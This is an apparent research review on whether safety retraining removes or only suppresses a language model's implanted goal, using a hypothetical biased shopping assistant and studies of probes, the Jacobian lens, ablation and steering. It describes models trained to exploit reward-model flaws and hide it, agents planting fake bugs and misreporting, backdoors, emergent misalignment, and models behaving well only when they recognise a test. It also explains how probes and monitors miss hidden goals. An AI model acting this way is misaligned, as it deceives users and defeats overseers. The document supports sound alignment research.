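A probe fitted before the retraining and applied unchanged, like those Shrivastava and Holtzman carried over from base models, can't have been fitted to a new difference. But if such a probe failed on the retrained shopping assistant, that would not show that the old pattern was gone. In the harmfulness experiments, the updated probes had to rotate by up to about 90 degrees to match the changing activations, so a fixed probe could have missed information that was still there. The company trained its assistant on answers and not against a probe, so the training didn't reward evading one, but ordinary training also changes activations.

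The simplest safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to an otherwise identical assistant that never had the secret training. If the probe's AUROC is 0.96 there and 0.97 on the retrained assistant, nearly all of its success comes from the assistant's ordinary understanding of shopping requests. The defection probes passed a similar check, since they failed to separate the two classes on a model without sleeper training. The company should compare the size of the readings as well as the AUROC, because a trace of the old goal might strengthen a signal that is present in every assistant.

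### Reading about a goal without pursuing it

Unlike a model organism, a clean model usually has not been trained to pursue the goal, and it may never have encountered the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by building a model organism in stages.

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up news articles, paper abstracts and company memos that described these flaws as real. After this training, the model had learned about the flaws but exploited them about as rarely as the original Haiku did. The researchers then trained it to exploit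 47 of them, first with example answers and then with rewards. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

The researchers held back the other five biases to test whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or something more general. The model exploited those five too, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new biases described in an article in its prompt, and did so more when the article attributed them to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians. A copy not trained on the documents showed much less of this behavior, so the generalization depended on knowing about the biases.

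Marks and colleagues conclude that the model has the objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. By "objective" they mean that it behaves consistently with pursuing that aim in many settings, including ones outside its training, whether or not it represents the aim internally. This is close to the view that having a goal is a matter of how a system behaves. The five held-out biases provide evidence of such an objective, which a probe fitted to the other 47 would not. A similar test of the original shopping assistant would check whether it favored Seller A in ways that the secret training never covered, such as playing down a product recall.

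Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. When trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the model also exploited the held-out biases. A version trained only on good examples generalized less well, so the training method affects whether a model learns a general aim or a collection of habits, even when the documents and biases are the same.

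Sheshadri and colleagues also searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama. They found one feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the training documents that described the biases. They take this as a sign that the model had connected the behavior with what it had read. It also means a high reading doesn't show whether the model is exploiting a bias or reading about one. In the original Llama, the feature was mostly active on technical subjects such as chemistry.

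Marks and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. One of their auditors discovered the secret in 90 minutes by looking at which features were active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." An ordinary text search for that sentence, using a small separate model, later turned up the same incriminating documents. The feature that led the auditor to them might have been responding only to text about AI. But related features were active where the search failed, such as on examples of the odd behavior. Two of them were active at the start of more than 90 percent of the model's replies to everyday questions. A mention in the text can't explain this activity, but the model's knowledge of the biases still might.

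### What the Jacobian lens surfaced

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, avoids some of these problems because it needs no labels. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates an activation into the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

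To build it, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's activation at that position and every later one. They average this over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into scores for words, just as the model does at its last layer:

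scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into one score per token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the highest-scoring words.

A probe finds whatever correlates with the researcher's labels. The lens uses no labels and relies instead on how activations affect the output. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the advantage of this approach: a method based on correlation also picks up ideas that merely tend to accompany a concept, whereas a tiny change to the activation gives the model little opportunity to add its own associations. But the lens averages this effect over ordinary texts, so it may not hold for a particular prompt.

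Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to the model organism from Marks and colleagues at the start of its replies. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on recipe requests, where the model was inclined to add chocolate, and also on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the implanted objective. The arithmetic question doesn't mention rewards or include a character who wants them, so two of the four explanations are very unlikely here. The words must reflect something the special training left behind.

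It is harder to tell whether that something is pursuit of the objective or just knowledge of it. A second organism in the same paper bears on this. Its makers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it in coding environments, where it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training then improved its behavior in conversation but not on agentic coding tasks. Anthropic's researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding prompts at each stage of training and counted words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" among the top ten.

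On a request to write a credit card number validator, a clean model's top words included "code" and "request", while the misaligned model's included "fraud" and "secretly". But the deception words were already common in the version that had only been trained on the documents, before any training rewarded it for cheating. Rewarding it for coding made them more common, and safety training made them somewhat less so. Training on documents can also change a model's behavior, so the words in that version might reflect more than information from the documents. They still show that such words can appear in a model that nobody has trained to cheat. The same may be true of "reward" and "bias" in the other organism, and the version trained only on documents about the biases would be the right one to check.

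The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. Anthropic's researchers caution that a misaligned behavior might become so practiced that it no longer passes through the representations the lens can read. A reader commenting on Nanda's review tested the lens as a detector on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, and a method that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, however, the lens stayed close to chance.

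The next shopping assistant might know of the goal only from reading about it. Once the company discovers the secret training, reporters may write about it, and their articles may end up in that assistant's training data. The assistant could then associate its own role with favoring Seller A without ever having done so, and a probe or a lens might detect that association. To find out how much of a reading comes from such knowledge, the company could train a clean copy of the assistant on the articles alone, confirm that its answers stay fair, and take the same reading from it.

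## Whether safety training erased, disconnected, outweighed or confined the goal

Suppose the shopping assistant's probe passes all of those controls by beating the word vectors, responding when the researcher swaps the sellers' prices, and doing much worse on a clean assistant that has only read about the scandal. The company can then be fairly confident that the secret training left a signal in the network, but how the retraining made the answers fair despite that signal is still in dispute.

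The goal is erased if the network no longer produces the signal, and disconnected if the network still produces it but the answer no longer depends on it. The goal is outweighed if the signal still pushes the answer toward Seller A but something stronger pushes it away. It is confined if the signal still determines the answer, but only on some inputs, such as gift requests. People who treat a surviving representation as a surviving risk mostly worry about outweighed and confined goals, while people who think a probe reveals only information mostly have disconnected goals in mind.

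### Four ways to reach 1.8 percent

Let z be the strength of the goal signal on a request, and suppose that before the retraining the chance of favoring Seller A was

P(favors Seller A) = σ(−4 + 2z)

where σ is the sigmoid function. When the old goal called for a slanted answer, z was 3 and the chance was σ(2), or 88 percent. On other requests z was 0 and the chance was σ(−4), or 1.8 percent, which we can treat as the error rate of a fair assistant.

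The retraining might cut the weight on z from 2 to 0. The goal is then disconnected, and the chance is 1.8 percent whatever z is. Or the retraining might keep the weight at 2 and lower the constant from −4 to −10. The goal is then outweighed, and the chance at z = 3 is σ(−10 + 6), which is also 1.8 percent. Neither change affects z, so a probe that reads z performs as well as it did before.

If a researcher artificially raises z to 6, the first assistant still favors Seller A only 1.8 percent of the time, while the second returns to favoring it 88 percent of the time, or σ(−10 + 12). The table also shows the other two outcomes.

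| Outcome | Chance of favoring Seller A after retraining | Ordinary request, old goal applies | Gift request, old goal applies | Ordinary request, z pushed to 6 | Can a probe read z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | σ(−4 + 2z), but z is now always 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 99.97% | No |
| Disconnected | σ(−4) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | Yes |
| Outweighed | σ(−10 + 2z) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 88% | Yes |
| Confined | σ(−4 + 2z) for gifts, σ(−4) otherwise | 1.8% | 88% | 1.8% | Yes |

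The push has the largest effect in the assistant whose goal is erased. That network no longer produces the signal, but its later layers still respond when the push restores it. A successful push therefore shows only that the later layers can use the signal, and the researcher needs the probe to tell whether the network still produces it.

Pushing z to 6 also makes the signal twice as strong as it ever was in this example, which may be outside the network's normal activity. If no customer's request takes z above 3, the 88 percent chance will never occur in use. Smaller increases matter more, since the chance in the outweighed case is 12 percent at z = 4 and 50 percent at z = 5. The company would therefore want to know how much z varies between requests.

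Real training could easily produce a mixture. A weight of 1 and a constant of −7 also give a rate of 1.8 percent at z = 3, and 27 percent at z = 6. Confinement is easy to miss because the overall rate of slanted answers can stay low. If gifts make up 1 percent of the requests where the old goal applies, the rate across all those requests is only 2.7 percent.

Researchers who measure only behavior use some of these words more loosely. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) installs one backdoor, then trains in a second, and counts the first as "erased" if its trigger rarely sets off the old attack and has not begun to set off the new one. A disconnected or outweighed backdoor could also meet that standard. The study calls a backdoor "rerouted" if its old trigger sets off the new attack. A probe for that trigger might still work, even though the trigger now leads to different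 behavior.

### Information usually outlasts the behavior

Some of the best evidence on erasure comes from the reverse of safety training, where researchers take a model that refuses harmful requests and train it to comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) did this to three code-writing models. Their refusals weakened badly, but new probes on the late layers still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC above 0.97.

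This is the shopping assistant's situation in reverse, because these models have lost a good disposition but kept the information it relied on. Nobody would take the probe's success as a sign that they are still disposed to refuse, so anyone who takes the shopping assistant's probe as a sign that it is still disposed to favor Seller A needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

Probes fitted after training are a weak test of what survived, for the reasons given earlier. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting probes to the intact models and applying them unchanged after a small amount of harmful training. Across 72 measurements on six models, the AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. But the scores for both kinds of prompt had shifted, as they did in the models trained against a frozen probe, and in 49 of the 72 measurements the original threshold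 classified at most 60 percent of prompts correctly.

The same study also tested three of its model families in their base versions, which had no safety training. The probe's AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944 on these and 0.946 to 0.976 on the safety-trained versions. Most of what the probe could read therefore came from ordinary pretraining. If a company finds its signal intact after retraining, the signal may be older than the behavior and may serve many other purposes, in which case there was no reason to expect retraining to remove it.

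These results show that training can change a behavior drastically while leaving the related information in place. But recognizing a harmful request is not the same as having a goal, and a commercial bias from one secret round of training may be easier to erase than a distinction the model has used since pretraining.

### How GPT-2 stopped swearing

To tell the other outcomes apart, researchers have to trace how training changed the route from the information to the output. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI. They fitted a linear probe that distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94 percent accuracy, then looked for the parts of the network whose outputs pointed in the probe's direction.

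Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron compares the incoming activation h with a fixed list of weights k, called its key, and adds a second fixed list v, called its value, to the activation. The amount it adds is

m = f(k·h)

where f is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows roughly in line with positive ones. The neurons whose values pointed most nearly in the probe's direction turned out to promote swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one such neuron's value from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

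Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the weights in every part of the network, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, were almost identical to the originals.

What had changed was the activation that reached those neurons. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent offset δ, so a toxic neuron now computed

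m = f(k·h + k·δ)

and since k·δ was typically negative, it fired less. This is close to the lowered constant in the toy case. A provocative prompt still pushes toward the toxic neurons, and the neurons can still write toxic words, but the offset counteracts the push. The offset came largely from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2 an inactive neuron still adds a small negative multiple of its value, so slight changes to thousands of them can move the activation without disturbing much else.

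To confirm this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of the seven neurons that best matched the probe by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The result shows that the toxic neurons were still connected to the output, but it is weaker evidence that the offset had been suppressing them. Multiplying k by ten never changes whether k·h is positive, so it does not enlarge the regions of activation space in which the neurons fire, although Lee and colleagues describe it that way. It makes neurons that were already firing fire at least ten times as strongly, which would probably make a model more toxic whether or not anyone had trained it to be polite.

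### Many small shifts

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that the toxic neurons explained only a small part of the drop in toxicity. They trained four models in the same way, including GPT-2 medium, then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons explained the drop, this change alone should have reproduced most of it.

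| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons set to post-DPO levels | Original model with all four helpful groups set to post-DPO levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for 24 percent of the drop in GPT-2 medium and only 2.5 percent in Gemma. (The toxicity scores are not comparable with the earlier study's because a different classifier produced them.)

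The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the first set into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Activation fell in the neurons pointing toward toxicity and rose in those pointing away from it. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO levels reproduced at least most of the improvement in every model and exceeded it in two, probably because this left out the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction DPO had increased.

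Yang and colleagues also imitated the training without changing any weights. They adjusted the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, though it made them slightly worse at continuing ordinary text.

On this evidence, safety training mostly outweighed the toxicity, through many slight changes rather than one strong one. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in a network might bring the toxicity back. They didn't test that, and one could argue the opposite, since the changes are spread over a hundred thousand neurons and disrupting a few would leave the rest in place. Their grouping of neurons also assumes that toxicity lies along one direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron often reduced toxicity along one and increased it along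 another.

We don't know how far this extends to other training. DPO penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. They contrast their result with work by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning without such a penalty added localized "wrappers" in the late layers. The company's retraining on example answers might therefore have left a more concentrated change, which would be easier to find and possibly easier to undo. A tendency to swear when provoked is also simpler than a goal because it doesn't involve choosing means to an end, so we can't infer from these studies whether a model's ability to plan around an old aim would survive in the same way.

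### Clean on the standard test

Both toxicity studies tested models on prompts known to bring out the behavior, but a company usually doesn't have a list of such prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They tested it on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers per question from each of three training runs.

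After training on 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then asked the same eight questions but told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code examples but contains nothing harmful. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent, and nearly all of them came from two questions. The original GPT-4o gave none.

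The 0.41 percent rate is about 10 answers in 2,400, if every answer counted. Dubiński and colleagues note that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers to about 20 percent of such questions, and to 65 percent when the prompt resembles a coding task. The benign training therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the coding context. The standard test missed a small remainder, which could still matter for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

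Mixing the two kinds of data in one round of training hid far more misalignment. After training on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent benign conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the plain questions, but 22.3 percent of the time with the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model trained on good and bad examples together can learn which contexts go with each, so the original training may already confine the goal. If the shopping assistant's secret training had mixed slanted gift recommendations with fair answers to everything else, its bias would have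 been confined to gift recommendations from the start.

The company could test gift requests if it knew to look there, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the relevant context can be hard to guess. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model less likely to learn the odd answers as a general habit, because the instruction already explains them. With no instruction, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and many also did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs.

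Dubiński and colleagues propose that bad training changes both a model's overall tendencies and its behavior in particular contexts, and that benign training mainly removes the first change. They measured only behavior, so two different mechanisms could explain the context-specific change. The signal for misbehavior might be present on every prompt but affect the answer only in a coding context, as in the confined row of the toy table. Or the network might produce the signal only when something in the prompt resembles code.

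In the second case, a probe run on ordinary requests would find nothing, and the company could conclude that the goal was erased when it was only inactive outside a context that the requests did not contain. Even in the right context, a probe fitted to the ordinary form of a behavior can miss a triggered form that the model represents differently. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model switch to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that normally marks French text, and language probes kept classifying the activations as English through much of the network.

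### What relapse does and does not reveal

If safety training merely outweighed a goal, further training might lead the model to pursue it again. He and colleagues' cheating model partly relapsed after unrelated training. They tested this more widely by judging each suppression method on both its immediate effect and how well that effect lasted.

One method was fine-tuning on example answers, and another was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. He et al. also introduced a GRPO variant called PEARL. It cuts off answers in which the original model was cheating at a random point, then trains the model both to recover from there and to answer well from the start. The figures below give the percentage of GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers that a misleading hint flipped. Before suppression, it was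 70.3%.

| Method | Right after suppression | After 500 more cheating examples | After 2,000 more cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

The toy case suggests why PEARL might last longer. Training that uses only z = 3 can stop once the constant reaches −10. If cut-off cheating answers produce a stronger signal, say z = 6, training must also lower the rate there, which takes a constant of −16 or a smaller weight on z. Either change would mean that it took a larger disturbance to undo the suppression. He and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model learns to recover from partly misaligned states. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, example answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

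The jump from 5.9 to 35.5 percent doesn't prove that the old habit was still there, because 2,000 lessons in cheating could teach a model to cheat from scratch. A second experiment includes a comparison that helps separate the two explanations. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to open questions were misaligned, suppressed the misalignment in several ways, and then trained the resulting models on insecure code again. They also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had no earlier training of this kind, on the same insecure code. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. The GRPO and PEARL models were first trained briefly on example answers.

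| Model | Before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |
| Suppressed with example answers | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| Suppressed with GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |

The models whose earlier misalignment had been suppressed became misaligned more slowly than the original model, which had never been misaligned. If suppression had merely hidden the old misalignment, they should have become misaligned faster. But this doesn't show that the misalignment was erased. The suppressed models had just had safety training that the original had not, and this may have made them resistant enough to the new training to hide a remaining tendency. Relearning speed is informative only when the comparison model has had the same safety training without the earlier bad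 training.

Unrelated training also affected the two kinds of misbehavior differently. In the model suppressed with example answers, training on 6,000 math and coding problems nearly doubled the rate of cheating on hints. In the insecure code experiment, the same kind of training lowered misaligned answers from 3.62 to 0.88 percent. A company that retrained its assistant on one unrelated task and saw no relapse could not assume that another task would be equally safe.

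He and colleagues did not measure activations, so none of their figures can be assigned to one of the four outcomes with confidence. Their "probe" was another language model that read the written reasoning on 30 questions and checked whether it was heading for the hinted answer even when the final answer was correct. This happened in 33 percent of the cheating model's correct answers, and in at most 7 percent after any of the suppression methods. The training had changed the written reasoning as well as the final answers, but written reasoning is still output and can't show what happened to the goal in the model's activations.

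A relapse may not involve the old signal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a set of persona directions from a model's activations throughout a round of training that normally causes broad misalignment. The model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions, while the same training without the removal produced them in 58 groups. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly penalized changes in a chosen set of internal features. When training continued longer, misalignment came back, apparently through other directions in the same layer, and blocking a larger set of features reduced it again. If the shopping assistant started favoring Seller A after another round of training, the researcher would need to check whether its answers depended on the signal the probe had been reading or on something new.

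### The length of the answers

All of this assumes that the retraining worked because its examples showed good behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, it worked largely because of the length of the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. At intervals, they tested the model on eight harmless open-ended questions.

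In the first results, about 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the model's misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers gave it the risky advice a second time. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the safe advice had erased the misalignment and made the model resistant to it.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and a test with medical advice showed a similar pattern. The study does not establish how the difference in length had made the effect of the safety training look permanent. The model may have learned to associate misbehavior with short answers and good behavior with long ones, which would be a form of confinement.

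The study also looked for an internal sign of the change. Its training altered only small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, and the researchers tracked the direction in which these moved. An abrupt turn appeared around step 200 of the first round, as earlier work had led them to expect, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later rounds. The movements oscillated in much the same way whether the model was getting better or worse. These measurements covered only the weights of one model, and a probe on its activations might have been more informative. Still, they give no support to the idea that a company could tell when a goal disappears by watching the weights during retraining.

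The shopping assistant's retraining could easily have had the same flaw. A fair comparison of two sellers has to cover prices, delivery and returns for both, so it will usually be longer than a plain recommendation of Seller A. If the company didn't control for length, the assistant may have learned to be fair only in long answers. The company could find out by asking for one-sentence recommendations, and by repeating the retraining with fair answers as short as the slanted ones.

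## Causal tests that separate an inert representation from an active goal

A disconnected goal and an outweighed one can give the same probe reading and the same fair answers, so the company has to intervene on the shopping assistant to tell them apart. It can remove the old signal, strengthen it, copy in activations from the version before the retraining, train the assistant on the old behavior again, or change which seller the signal favors. Each test can mislead and needs its own control.

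### Removing the signal

Ablation tests whether behavior currently depends on a signal, so it bears most directly on whether a goal is active. The researcher removes the probe's direction from the assistant's activations and measures the change in its answers, or preferably in the log odds of a slanted answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. In the earlier toy calculation, both assistants favor Seller A 1.8 percent of the time, but removing the signal would lower the log odds by 6 if the goal was outweighed and leave them unchanged if it was disconnected.

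An intervention can remove more than the representation it targets. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes one set of probe directions after another. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares INLP with two gentler methods on the same model, BERT. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use, and distorts the rest of the activation less than INLP does.

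INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, while the other methods needed 41 each. An activation in BERT has only 768 entries, so INLP left little of it. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, it did so 94.1 percent of the time.

| Property removed | INLP (%) | Same number of random directions (%) | Mean projection (%) | Same number of random directions (%) | LEACE (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
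|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so it could not show that BERT used the property. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than removing random directions in all three cases. Their results also suggest that BERT depends on these properties much less than the INLP results would indicate.

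Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the removed labels back to BERT. If the missing information caused the drop, accuracy should recover. It rose to about 97 percent with both gentler methods and to between 87 and 97 percent with INLP. But 97 percent is higher than BERT's original accuracy, so this step may have done more than restore what the ablation removed.

Removing only a few random directions is also a weak control. Twelve random directions out of 768 carry very little of an activation, and removing them barely affected BERT. A fairer control for the shopping assistant would remove unrelated directions that carry as much of the activation as the suspected goal does.

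Ablation can also miss an active goal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that language models have backup components, which are normally dormant and start working when a researcher ablates another component. Suppose one component of the assistant adds 3 to Seller A's score, and a backup adds 3 minus whatever the first component added. Normally the backup adds nothing, but it adds 3 if the researcher removes the first component. The score therefore falls only if the researcher removes both.

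The company should run any ablation on the original, biased assistant first. If removing the signal doesn't reduce the bias there, a null result on the retrained assistant is very weak evidence that the signal is inert.

### Removing the restraint

Researchers can also remove whatever seems to suppress the old behavior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment of this kind on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's researchers trained the model to write short reflections on honesty and other principles when it was interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then had the model, without interruptions, summarize an agent's progress in 27 transcripts where the agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. The training lowered the dishonesty of the summaries from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

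The researchers next removed the directions that the Jacobian lens associates with 176 words about ethics and reflection. Dishonesty in the trained model went back up to 0.22, while in the untrained model it stayed at 0.25, so removing these directions does not make just any model less honest. The result was less clear on a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, because removing the directions raised both models' scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 in the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 in the untrained one.

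The company could also remove whatever the fair-comparison training added to the shopping assistant. If this brought back the preference for Seller A, and the same removal didn't produce that preference in an assistant that was never biased, then what the training added was probably outweighing the old goal.

A model's restraint may also depend on recognizing that it is being tested. In another experiment from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do something seriously harmful in a staged scenario. It declined in all 180 runs, and in 71 percent it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted the harmful act in 13 of the 180. It still declined on ethical grounds in the large majority of runs.

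This suggests that recognizing the test accounted for a small part of the model's restraint. However, the researchers report no control with random directions for this experiment, so general disruption may account for some of the 13 cases. A model that no longer mentions a test may also still recognize one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 2.3 percent of the time, but identified 45.5 percent of evaluations when asked afterwards.

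Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. None of these methods predicted it reliably, even though the model was using fairly obvious cues. Their review of earlier work also found that steering a model's awareness of tests can make it behave better or worse, depending on the model.

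If the shopping assistant were fair only when a request looked like a test, its old goal would still influence how it treated customers, but the company's tests would miss it. The company could check for this by ablating the assistant's representation that a request is a test, but it should also test the assistant on requests copied from real customers.

### Strengthening the signal

Steering adds a signal to the model, so it tests whether the model can adopt a goal. It is poor evidence that the model already had the goal, because the added signal can create the behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad advice. Adding these directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 45.4 percent as the steering grew stronger, while steering of the same strength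 in a random direction had no effect. At the highest strength, the steered model was more misaligned than a version trained on bad advice.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found similar effects in Qwen3.5-27B, but they depended heavily on the strength and layer of the steering. Moderate steering produced the most misalignment. Stronger steering made the text incoherent, which lowered the misalignment score without making the model safer. Steering at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only one strength at one layer could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

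Comparing how hard different models have to be pushed is more informative. The persona study edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the persona directions. The smallest push that restored the preference for misaligned answers was the same as before the edit. About 97 percent of the persona signal had also re-formed inside the directions that the edit was supposed to clear. The study concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

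The re-formed signal is better evidence for that conclusion than the unchanged push, because the later layers in the toy calculation responded to a push even when the goal was erased. The shopping assistant is best compared with a clean assistant that had the same fair-comparison training. If both start to favor Seller A at the same steering strength, steering gives no evidence that anything is left over from the secret training.

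### Persona directions during and after training

Researchers can add or remove a direction while a model trains or while a finished model answers. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) distinguishes the two and compares models steered during training with a model that had the same training without steering. The distinction matters because training can adjust the weights to compensate for the steering, while a finished model's weights stay fixed.

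The experiments on emergent misalignment show how much difference this makes. In the table, the figures for the 14-billion-parameter model come from the persona study, and the rest come from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, but the two papers used different questions and judges, so only figures in the same row can be safely compared.

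| Timing | Model and training data | Intervention | Misaligned answers, before and after | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 32B, bad medical advice | Remove the model's own persona direction | 21.4% → 9.8% | About 22% |
| Finished model | 14B, bad advice | Remove the persona directions | Down by 36% | Up by 1.6% |
| During training | 14B, bad advice | Remove the persona directions | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
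| During training | 7B, bad medical advice | Push away from the persona | 24.2% → 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| During training | 32B, bad medical advice | Push away from the persona | 19.2% → 28.4% | 12.0% |
| During training | 32B, insecure code | Push toward the persona | 0.50% → 0.50% | 0.58% |

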